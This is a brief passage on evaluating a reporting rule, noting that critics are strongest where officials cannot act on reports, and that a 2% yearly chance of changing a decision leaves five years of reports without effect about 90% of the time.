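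The critics' case is strongest where no official has the power or the staff to act on the reports. Judging a rule by its record is harder. If the chance of changing a decision really is 2% a year, five years of reports will change nothing about 90% of the time, even though the rule is worth having.
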